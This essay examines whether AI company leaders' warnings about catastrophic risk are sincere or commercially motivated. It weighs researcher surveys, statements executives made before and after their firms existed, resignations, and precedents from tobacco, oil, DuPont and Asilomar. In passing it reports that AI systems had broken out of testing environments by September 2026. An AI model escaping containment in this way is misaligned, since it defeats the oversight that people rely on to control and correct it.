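But people often become prominent in this debate because they hold strong opinions, and they don't all mean the same thing by catastrophe. The figure Amodei gave on a podcast in October 2023 was the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization," including through misuse or conflict between nations. Journalists who report it as his estimate of extinction overstate it.

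Surveys of ordinary researchers avoid the problem of fame. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They asked everyone about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. They also asked each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

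| What researchers estimated | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The group asked about extinction from loss of control gave a higher median than the group asked about extinction from AI in general, even though the first can't be more likely than the second, which includes it. The numbers are plainly rough impressions, and Grace and colleagues warn against treating them as a reliable guide to the truth. They are still good evidence that the worry extends far beyond the people who run AI companies.

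The trend is also hard to reconcile with the idea that money creates the fear. The median probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share who gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent in summer 2022, before ChatGPT, to 38 percent in autumn 2023, well into the investment boom.

Critics think the survey encourages alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective, and that to answer some, researchers had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, has also received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that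 treats AI as a threat to human existence.

Only 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, and who answers can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, answering a slightly altered version of one of the extinction questions, gave an average estimate of 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers. In the worst case for Grace and colleagues, nobody who ignored their invitation would have put the risk at 5 percent or more, and less than a tenth of all the researchers would hold that view.

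Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers these objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress," and about 95 percent of the people who answered one question reached the end. She also found that the median was still 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and these people are unlikely to have volunteered in order to spread alarm. Researchers in industry and in universities both had medians of at least 5 percent, so working in industry doesn't seem to be what makes researchers worry.

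*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a second large survey, with a very different headline result. The survey asked researchers in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. About 3 percent named existential risk, compared with 11 percent who named malicious use and 5 percent who named hype. Another 4 percent named problems of alignment and control, which many people would count as part of the same fear as existential risk. The paper analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4 percent of those invited, which is an even lower response rate than in the AI Impacts survey.

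The two surveys don't contradict each other. Someone can think a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening and still worry most about something more immediate. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed also worried about a range of nearer dangers, and 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Concerns were also spread widely in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts each chose the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for the years up to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 percent.

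Critics can fairly conclude that executives who dwell on extinction don't speak for most researchers. But employees of AI businesses lean the opposite way from what the hype hypothesis would suggest. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at firms were more likely than those elsewhere to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 percent versus 4 percent). Most of these firms were presumably not frontier labs, so we can infer little from this about Anthropic's staff.

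The strongest survey evidence for the sceptics comes from superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events and nothing to sell. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent among AI experts. However, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd has long argued that people should take advanced AI seriously, so he is not neutral, and forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress could still be right about its danger. Still, his comparison weakens the assumption that executives exaggerate what their products will be able to do.

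### Statements from before the money

Experts were discussing the risks of superintelligence before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) links to a 62-page transcript, dated October 27, 2013, in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others debate strategy for AI safety. Alexander says Amodei didn't work in technology then. The transcript supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who remember discussing the danger with Amodei before he joined OpenAI.

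His main proposal is nearly as old. In a podcast interview in July 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, Amodei said he feared that competing organisations would neglect safety, and hoped that they could be made to cooperate. He asked Congress and rival labs for much the same thing in 2026. Anthropic didn't exist in 2017, which is evidence that he didn't invent the idea of a coordinated slowdown to protect its lead. But this doesn't show that he would still support the idea if Anthropic were far behind its rivals.

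Altman has been less consistent. A few months after his 2015 warning about superhuman AI, he predicted that AI would probably destroy the world, but that there would be some "great companies" along the way. In January 2023 he described his worst case as "lights out for all of us." By November he was saying, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and his 2024 essay on the coming age of AI didn't mention extinction. Lovely attributes the change to OpenAI's approach to profitability.

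The change wasn't quite as smooth as that suggests, because Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in 2026. But he softened his warnings while OpenAI had more to sell every year, which is hard to explain if warning about danger helps sell AI. His record fits the broader idea that executives warn less when warnings become inconvenient. It also fits an honest change of mind, since people had used ChatGPT for two years without a catastrophe.

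### What they said in private

Private remarks should be more revealing, because people don't make them to impress the public. In 2017 Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* report in which Hedley recalls proposing a coalition of labs to prevent a dangerous arms race. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, couldn't see how the plan would help OpenAI beat its competitors. Hedley remembers him asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

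If Hedley remembers correctly, the executive most concerned with money saw no commercial value in the safety plan. That counts against the theory that OpenAI's early talk of danger was a business strategy, although Hedley was describing someone who had rejected his advice.

In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk alleged that Altman had emailed him in 2015, "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation." The email shows that Altman was willing to promise support for regulation before OpenAI had a product or smaller rivals that regulation could burden. But it is hard to interpret, because Altman was writing to a prospective donor who feared AI and may have made the promise to win his backing.

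In 2023 Humanloop, a software company, published a blog post about a conversation with Altman, then took it down at OpenAI's request. According to the post, Altman wanted regulation of future models but thought restricting existing ones would be a big mistake. He told senators much the same thing that month, so the deleted post isn't evidence that he was hiding a cynical view of the danger.

Coxon claimed in his resignation thread that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, their public warnings understate what they believe. But this is one man's impression of his colleagues, and he wanted readers to be alarmed. In these accounts, nobody privately treats extinction as a useful selling point, but only a tiny share of the companies' internal messages has become public.

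### What people gave up by leaving

A resignation can be evidence that a person's warnings are sincere, and the evidence is stronger the more the person gave up. Hinton left his job at Google in 2023 and began warning full-time about AI. He was 75 and had already won the highest award in computer science, so he gave up less than a younger researcher would have. But he did lose something else by warning publicly that his life's work might destroy the world.

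Daniel Kokotajlo took a clearer financial risk. When he quit OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Alexander writes that this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back former employees' vested shares, but Kokotajlo couldn't count on that when he refused. The size of the sacrifice he was prepared to make shows his sincerity. He has put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent.

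Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, the day after Coxon resigned, that he had given up his Anthropic equity. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. Alexander guesses that the options were worth millions of dollars. Coxon got an enormous audience in return, but he had no reason to expect one, since Leike's similar post had reached far fewer people.

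These cases are strong evidence that some people who know the labs from the inside are sincerely afraid. They don't show how common this fear is, because an employee who leaves after deciding that the danger is exaggerated has no dramatic story to give a newspaper. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*), but Amodei kept his job and his shares.

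### Alexander's argument and its weak points

In his essay of October 15, 2026, Alexander concluded that all the stories of a corporate plot were "clearly false." He argued that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb."

Alexander's claim about outside experts is roughly right but too strong. He cites the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or more. That is close to the lower end of Amodei's range. But earlier rounds usually had a median of 5 percent, and most researchers name something else when asked for their main worry. Alexander also writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, although he has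 just said that Hinton quit his job at Google.

The claim that the plots would be dumb is the least useful evidence. Companies often pursue foolish strategies, and whether frightening people is foolish depends on how investors, customers and legislators respond.

The evidence from before the companies existed is the strongest part of the case, but it can't explain later changes in what people said, because someone can hold a belief for a decade and mention it only when it helps them. Amodei's fears in 2013 don't explain why he said in November 2024 that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down," or why he called for a slowdown less than two years later.

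Alexander's defenders can reply that the models changed. By September 2026, AI systems had broken out of testing environments, which gave Amodei a new reason to speak. If his emphasis followed Anthropic's commercial needs, critics should be able to show that he warned more when warnings helped the company. His statements about jobs, at least, did not follow that pattern.

Sincere people can also become prominent because their beliefs are useful. For example, 1,000 people might want to start AI labs, 100 of whom fear that AI will cause human extinction. If investors find the fearful ones more impressive, they might fund 10 of them and 10 of the other 900. Half of the funded founders would then warn about extinction, compared with a tenth of all applicants. The founders who warn would be sincere and would have held this view before getting any money, but investors' preferences would still explain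 why warnings are so common among founders.

This possibility is the strongest remaining version of the hype hypothesis, and Anthropic's early history gives it some support. Its first investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who also fund work on AI safety, so concern about the danger probably did help it raise money. But these investors were drawn to a founder who shared their fear, whereas the advertising version describes investors who hear about danger and conclude that the product must be powerful. Most later investors may also have ignored the founders' fears and backed them because the founders had believed in AI's power and so started building it early.

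A company can similarly decide which employees to put forward, but Hubinger would be an odd choice for Anthropic's marketing. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he publicly agreed with Coxon's criticism and said that Anthropic had no plan yet. Allowing employees to speak this openly may help Anthropic recruit worried researchers, but it also gives the company's opponents a damaging quotation.

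Sincere fear can also lead to conclusions that suit a company. Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026), published two weeks after his first essay, opposes the view that safety-minded companies and their employees are morally obliged to stop. He would prefer a global pause, but if none is possible, he wants the companies that take safety seriously to get as far ahead as they can and then use their lead to work on making AI safe. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same as a plan to dominate AI, since in both, the people who consider themselves the good guys race to build it first.

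Buterin's objection shows why proof of sincerity would leave many critics unsatisfied, though it doesn't show that anyone is lying. Anthropic's shareholders benefit from the company's belief that it must stay ahead. Alexander answers part of this by pointing out that people in AI safety mostly favoured such a plan from the field's beginnings until about 2023, so they didn't adopt it to justify the recent profits. But some of them founded or joined AI companies in those years, and a researcher who owns shares in a lab is poorly placed to judge whether the lab should stop.

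Warnings can also benefit people outside the companies, by bringing a professor attention, a nonprofit donations or a former employee a new career. Johnston (2026) accepts in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that many well-funded groups are pushing the message about AI risk, but argues that industry insiders promote the attacks on it. Outsiders can also depend on good relations with the labs. In *What just happened?*, a member of the AI safety community admits voting down a critical post, probably for fear of alienating OpenAI.

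The outsiders are not fully independent of one another either. Amodei, Yudkowsky and Christiano were debating or working together years before most people had heard of AI risk, and Alexander has worked with Kokotajlo on forecasts. Goldman's reasoning about experts who agree implies that their shared alarm is weaker evidence than the same alarm from people who had never met.

These incentives reduce the weight of a famous outsider's warning, but they don't make it evidence that AI companies warn for profit. A professor who exaggerates to win a grant would do so whether or not Anthropic sold any subscriptions. The incentives also don't explain the survey results well. Most respondents had no book to promote or organisation to fund, and AI Impacts paid them about $50 each, whatever risk they reported.

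## Other industries that publicised or admitted their products' dangers

The record of other industries might show whether a company can expect to gain by warning that its product is dangerous. If firms that care only about profit rarely stress the dangers of what they sell, a firm that does so is more likely to mean it. Many people who have no AI to sell also fear it, but their fear doesn't show whether a company can expect to gain from such warnings.

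The choice of examples can determine the conclusion. Critics of AI companies can cite Philip Morris, which campaigned for the regulation of cigarettes, and defenders can cite the many firms that hid their products' dangers. A fairer comparison would include a well-documented case for each way that talk of danger could affect a firm's income: putting buyers off, bringing in rules that hurt rivals, creating demand for a substitute or for protection, or attracting people who enjoy risk. It would also include a case in which people warned about their own work before anyone had made money from it.

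### Denial

In December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for the survival of their industry, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. With the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. In its first public statement, the committee promised research under "a scientist of unimpeachable integrity," with advice from scientists who had no stake in cigarettes.

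The promise was part of a plan to create doubt. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how John Hill, who ran the public relations firm, persuaded the executives that funding research would serve them better than avoiding it. The companies could then publicise the scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease. American cigarette sales kept rising until 1981.

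Through the 1980s the tobacco companies also denied that nicotine was addictive, because their defence in court was that smokers had freely chosen the risk. An industry memo quoted in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have." In 2006 a federal judge ruled that Philip Morris and other companies had broken racketeering law. An appeals court upheld the ruling and found that the companies had known their statements were false (quoted in Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, *Compromise or Capitulation?*, 2009).

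The oil companies behaved in much the same way over climate change. Exxon's scientists told its managers in the late 1970s that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet. In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute convened a group, including an Exxon lobbyist, that drafted a plan to convince the American public that climate science was uncertain. Exxon later endorsed a carbon tax, but in 2021 Greenpeace secretly filmed one of its lobbyists saying that the tax would never happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. Exxon's chief executive replied that the lobbyist's remarks didn't represent its position. Critics of AI companies have no similar recording of a lobbyist saying that a company's warnings about AI are a tactic.

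Other industries have used the same methods as the tobacco industry. The sugar industry set up its own research body in 1943, and the European Environment Agency has noted that other corporate interest groups appear to use similar tactics. Denial therefore looks like the normal response of a firm whose product turns out to be dangerous.

### Whether AI companies do the reverse

Tobacco executives answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Experts for Meta and YouTube did the same in court in March 2026, when the companies were accused of designing addictive products. Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch accepts that AI companies have broken with this pattern and finds the change suspicious. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future risks and suggest that only they can control what they build.

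Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. Before 2023, he writes, official American and European documents on AI risk dealt with proven problems and never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. He adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

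This is compatible with a plan but doesn't show there was one. Kayser-Bril himself thinks the executives more likely noticed the story's power than agreed on it at a secret meeting. The AI Act that Europe adopted in 2024 kept its rules on high-risk systems and added duties for the most capable general-purpose models, so if the companies talked about extinction to avoid regulation, they didn't succeed there. Kayser-Bril's supporting example is also weak. He says Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop a high-speed railway in California, but the state began building the railway in 2015 anyway.

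He also claims that the nuclear industry always minimised its risks. It usually did in public, but in the 1950s reactor makers stressed the worst case to Congress, which could limit their liability. They said they couldn't go ahead if one accident might bankrupt them, and in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability at $560 million per accident. Sacks accuses the AI labs of something similar when he says they want official approval to replace product liability.

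The contrast with tobacco can equally support AI companies' defenders. Denying the danger would have been easier for AI executives in 2023 than for cigarette makers in 1953, because nobody had shown that AI could cause a catastrophe. Jensen Huang of Nvidia did deny it, and his company became one of the most valuable in the world.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris began to change its position only after heavy defeats. In October 1997 it told a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions," and the next year it and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. In 2001 it published a white paper asking Congress to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate cigarettes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), Philip Morris wouldn't accept the FDA having the power to ban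 cigarettes, or to cut their nicotine and tar so far that adult smokers no longer wanted them. The law Congress passed in June 2009 doesn't allow the FDA to ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero.

Philip Morris stood to gain a lot from the bill. It had half the American market, and the bill would restrict the advertising that smaller brands needed to catch up. Reuters' *Cigarette makers divided as US tobacco wars resume* (2007) reports that some people called an earlier version the "Marlboro Monopoly Act," after the company's main brand. Analysts told Reuters that Philip Morris could bear the costs of regulation more easily than its rivals and was ahead of them in developing a less harmful product, which the FDA could certify. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, said the bill restricted its ability to compete. A tobacco health expert quoted in *Thank You for Regulating* (2014) was also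 suspicious and proposed the name "Marlboro Protection Act." But leading public health groups also strongly supported the bill.

Reynolds, Lorillard and other manufacturers soon sued to overturn parts of the law (Myers, 2009, *RJR, Other Tobacco Companies Go To Court to Evade Regulation by FDA*). Their fears about market share did not clearly come true. Marlboro's share stayed above 38 percent from 2002 to 2013, with no obvious change after 2009, while Lorillard's Newport grew from 7.2 to 10.9 percent and Reynolds's Pall Mall from 1.7 to 8.9 percent. From 2014 to 2019 nearly all the leading brands lost share while moderately priced ones gained, according to *Trends in Overall and Menthol Market Shares of Leading Cigarette Brands* (Miller Lo, Young and colleagues, 2022). Marlboro might have lost more ground without the law, and a tax increase in 2009 probably helped cheap brands. Still, a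 firm can lobby for a rule in the hope of an advantage and gain little from it.

Philip Morris also wanted a better reputation. Glantz and colleagues describe Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan that Philip Morris began in 1996 to look like a responsible company again, which would help it keep political influence, customers and good staff. They add that the warning labels Congress required in 1965 had given cigarette makers a defence in court. In the company's market research, 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005).

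That finding makes Philip Morris a poor precedent for the advertising version of the hype hypothesis, because the company conceded a danger everyone knew about and hoped regulation would reassure people. It is a good precedent for the regulatory version, and for the suspicion that a company can benefit from a reputation for caution.

More recently, the tobacco industry has come closer to using warnings to sell its products. Philip Morris International, now a separate company, says its future lies in products less harmful than cigarettes, so it has a reason to remind smokers that cigarettes are bad for them. Levy, Thirlway and colleagues (2023) argue in *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?* that cigarette makers will follow through on such plans only under pressure from competitors. Their evidence comes from the United States, where cigarette companies'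 share of vaping sales in ordinary shops fell from 78 percent in September 2017 to 25 percent in July 2018, as the start-up Juul grew. Late in 2018 Altria, which owns Marlboro in the United States, bought a large stake in Juul.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont's first response resembled the tobacco industry's. It helped pay for research, asked officials to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that restrictions would threaten industries worth $8 billion a year. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed that CFCs posed a significant threat.

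Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain why DuPont changed its position on CFCs. After the United States phased out CFCs in most spray cans, producers had too many factories and the business became barely profitable. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s but stopped funding work on them because customers wouldn't pay more while CFCs were legal. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next summer two DuPont employees calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and in September 1986 the company called for a worldwide limit on CFCs.

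DuPont used mild language, writing that current emissions posed "no immediate hazard" but that a limit would be prudent while research continued. It added that substitutes could be on sale in about five years with the right incentives.

Only governments could provide those incentives, by restricting the cheaper CFCs. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. If the price rose fivefold and the quantity sold fell by 60 percent, revenue would double. Small producers, especially in developing countries, would lose the most.

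DuPont nevertheless wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while American officials wanted ten. In early March 1988, months after governments had agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production, DuPont still wrote that the evidence didn't call for "dramatic CFC emission reductions," in a letter quoted in Greenpeace's hostile report *Du Pont*. Later that month an international panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It was relying heavily on a substitute, 134a, which still needed at least five years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

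A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed money during that week. He may have been right, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that management had already decided in 1986 that the company's future depended on substitutes. They think science, politics and profit all contributed.

DuPont did not profit quite as planned. Electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped cleaning them, instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement. Congress taxed the windfall from the remaining CFCs and limited some of the substitutes. But the danger was real whatever DuPont's motives, and the Montreal Protocol has since halted 99 percent of production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

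DuPont's support for limits on CFCs shows that a company may seek limits on its own product for reasons other than fear. But DuPont could sell HFC-134a in place of CFCs, and AI labs have no comparable substitute for frontier models. The comparison would be much closer if a lab developed a safer kind of model that its rivals couldn't copy and then asked Congress to require its use.

### Selling protection, and selling danger

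Companies that sell protection have the most obvious reason to frighten people. In early 1992, newspapers warned that a computer virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on March 6. John McAfee, whose company sold antivirus software, said as many as 5 million computers might have the virus. Worried users bought protection, but only 10,000 to 20,000 computers reportedly lost data that day. McAfee's company went public that October. The warnings did lead some people to remove the virus in time, though probably not from millions of computers.

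McAfee warned about a virus someone else had written, so the alarm didn't reflect badly on his product. Anthropic came closest to his position with Claude Mythos Preview, when it warned of attacks by models like its own and offered the model to defenders. A security vendor's incentives could explain some of that publicity. Those incentives explain warnings of extinction less well, because no lab sells a remedy for extinction, unless letting the most careful company build the technology first counts as one.

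Some products attract customers because they are dangerous. In 2003 Smith & Wesson launched a revolver that it advertised as the most powerful in production, and people didn't take this as an admission of wrongdoing. Tough Mudder, which runs obstacle races, has used the "death waiver" that its runners sign as a selling point. These are the closest parallels in any established market to the claim that AI companies' warnings work as advertising.

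But runners choose the risk, and they expect to survive. Skydiving is frightening but quite safe. Americans made about 3.65 million jumps in 2023, and 10 people died, or one per 365,000 jumps. Hubinger estimates the chance of human extinction at more than 10 percent, which is over 36,000 times the risk of dying in one jump. Gun buyers want a weapon that is dangerous to other people. An army or a security firm might similarly pay more for an AI model because it is good at hacking, but it would be unlikely to pay more for one that its owner can't control.

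### Scientists who warned about their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, the biochemist Paul Berg described his plans to combine DNA from a monkey tumour virus with other DNA. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes his recollection that about eighty people discussed the hazards and prospects of such work until midnight. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues asked scientists to pause two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria resistance genes that their species didn't already have, and linking the genes of animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. *Trust in Science* explains that the scientists feared creating infectious agents that would behave unpredictably.

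The scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under four levels of physical containment, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. They also boasted in the first paragraph of the meeting's published statement, quoted in *CRISPR as agent*, that their method "promises to revolutionize the practice of molecular biology."

Asilomar is a natural precedent for people who think AI researchers are sincere, though some commercial interest was present. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed gene cloning, both signed Berg's letter. Less than four months later, Stanford University applied for a patent on their method, and the patent eventually earned about $255 million. Boyer also co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. It's hard to see how the pause contributed to the patent's earnings, since it also restricted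 work with Boyer and Cohen's own method, and the discussions had begun before there was anything to patent.

The organisers left biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda, so the argument that warnings distract from other problems has a parallel here too. The epidemics they feared never came, and American officials relaxed the rules within a few years. The fears were probably exaggerated, but they could still have been sincere. Unlike the AI labs after the 2023 pause letter, the biologists stopped the experiments they had called dangerous.

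### Where AI companies fit

| Case | Who was in danger | Substitute or remedy for sale | Rules that hurt rivals more | Timing relative to outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette makers, from 1953 | Mainly buyers | Filter cigarettes | None sought | Denied the danger after studies had shown it |
| Oil companies, from the 1980s | Everyone | Few | A carbon tax would hurt coal more | Cast doubt after their own scientists had warned them |
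| Philip Morris, 1997–2009 | Mainly buyers | Less harmful products, in development | Yes, according to rivals and analysts | Conceded the danger decades after the evidence |
| DuPont, 1986–1988 | Everyone | Yes, at a much higher price | Yes, for small producers | Supported limits a year after the ozone hole was reported |
| McAfee, 1992 | Buyers | Yes | None sought | Warned before the damage, on thin evidence |
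| Weapons and extreme sports | The target, or the buyer | Not needed | None sought | Nobody disputed the danger |
| Asilomar, 1974–1975 | Everyone | No | No clear advantage | Warned before any known harm |
| AI companies | Everyone | A reputation for caution and some security tools, but no substitute for AI | Depends on exemptions for small firms | Warned of extinction before any demonstration that AI could cause it |

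AI companies resemble DuPont in who faces the danger, and perhaps in who would gain from rules, but the timing of their warnings is closer to Asilomar's. Timing matters most for judging motive. Philip Morris and DuPont conceded dangers that outsiders had already documented, when denial was harming them, whereas Altman and Amodei spoke of catastrophe when denial would have done them little harm. However, Altman and Amodei also had less to protect, since OpenAI had no product in 2015 and Philip Morris had been selling cigarettes for a century when it conceded their dangers.

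A danger to everyone also affects sales differently from a danger to the buyer. Smokers can avoid most of the risk by not buying cigarettes, but cancelling a subscription to Claude wouldn't protect a customer from human extinction. A company should therefore lose fewer sales by warning of extinction than by warning of cancer. It may still lose some, because customers sometimes stop buying a product even when their own purchases barely add to the danger. American consumers turned against CFC sprays in the 1970s, although one can of hairspray made no measurable difference to the ozone layer. When Johnson Wax and other companies dropped the sprays, as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business was at risk.

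### What a few cases can establish

DuPont's case shows that a company can support limits on its own product partly for profit and still be right about the danger. But these examples can't show how often firms gain by stressing danger, because they are few and weren't picked at random. They are famous, usually because something went badly wrong. Even if eight firms had been picked at random and none had gained, the true share could be as high as 31 percent, since at that rate there would still be a 5 percent chance of finding none among eight (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05).

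The tobacco and sugar cases are also not independent. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that in 1954 the tobacco industry's research committee hired Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research body. Because the two industries shared a strategist, they are weaker evidence of a general habit of denial than if each had arrived at it separately.

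The available records also over-represent companies that denied their products' dangers. Historians know what cigarette executives said in private because lawsuits made millions of pages of their documents public. People rarely sue companies for exaggerating a danger, so the files of a firm that had profited from false alarm would probably still be private.

An analogy can also mislead when the cases differ in what caused the outcome. DuPont found regulation attractive because it expected to have substitutes to sell, and Philip Morris did because it had half the market and a terrible reputation. A critic who cites either company needs evidence that an AI lab is in a similar position.

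A researcher could estimate the base rate properly by starting from a list compiled for another purpose. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, for example, classifies more than 100 substances and exposures as known causes of cancer. For each one that companies sell, the researcher could record what the largest maker said in the years before and after the classification, and whether it had a substitute to offer. If 5 of 100 makers had stressed the danger, the rate would be 5 percent, with an uncertainty range of about 2 to 11 percent. The figure would still come mostly from old industries with sales to protect, so it would be a better guide to what Microsoft might say about AI than to what a new lab would.
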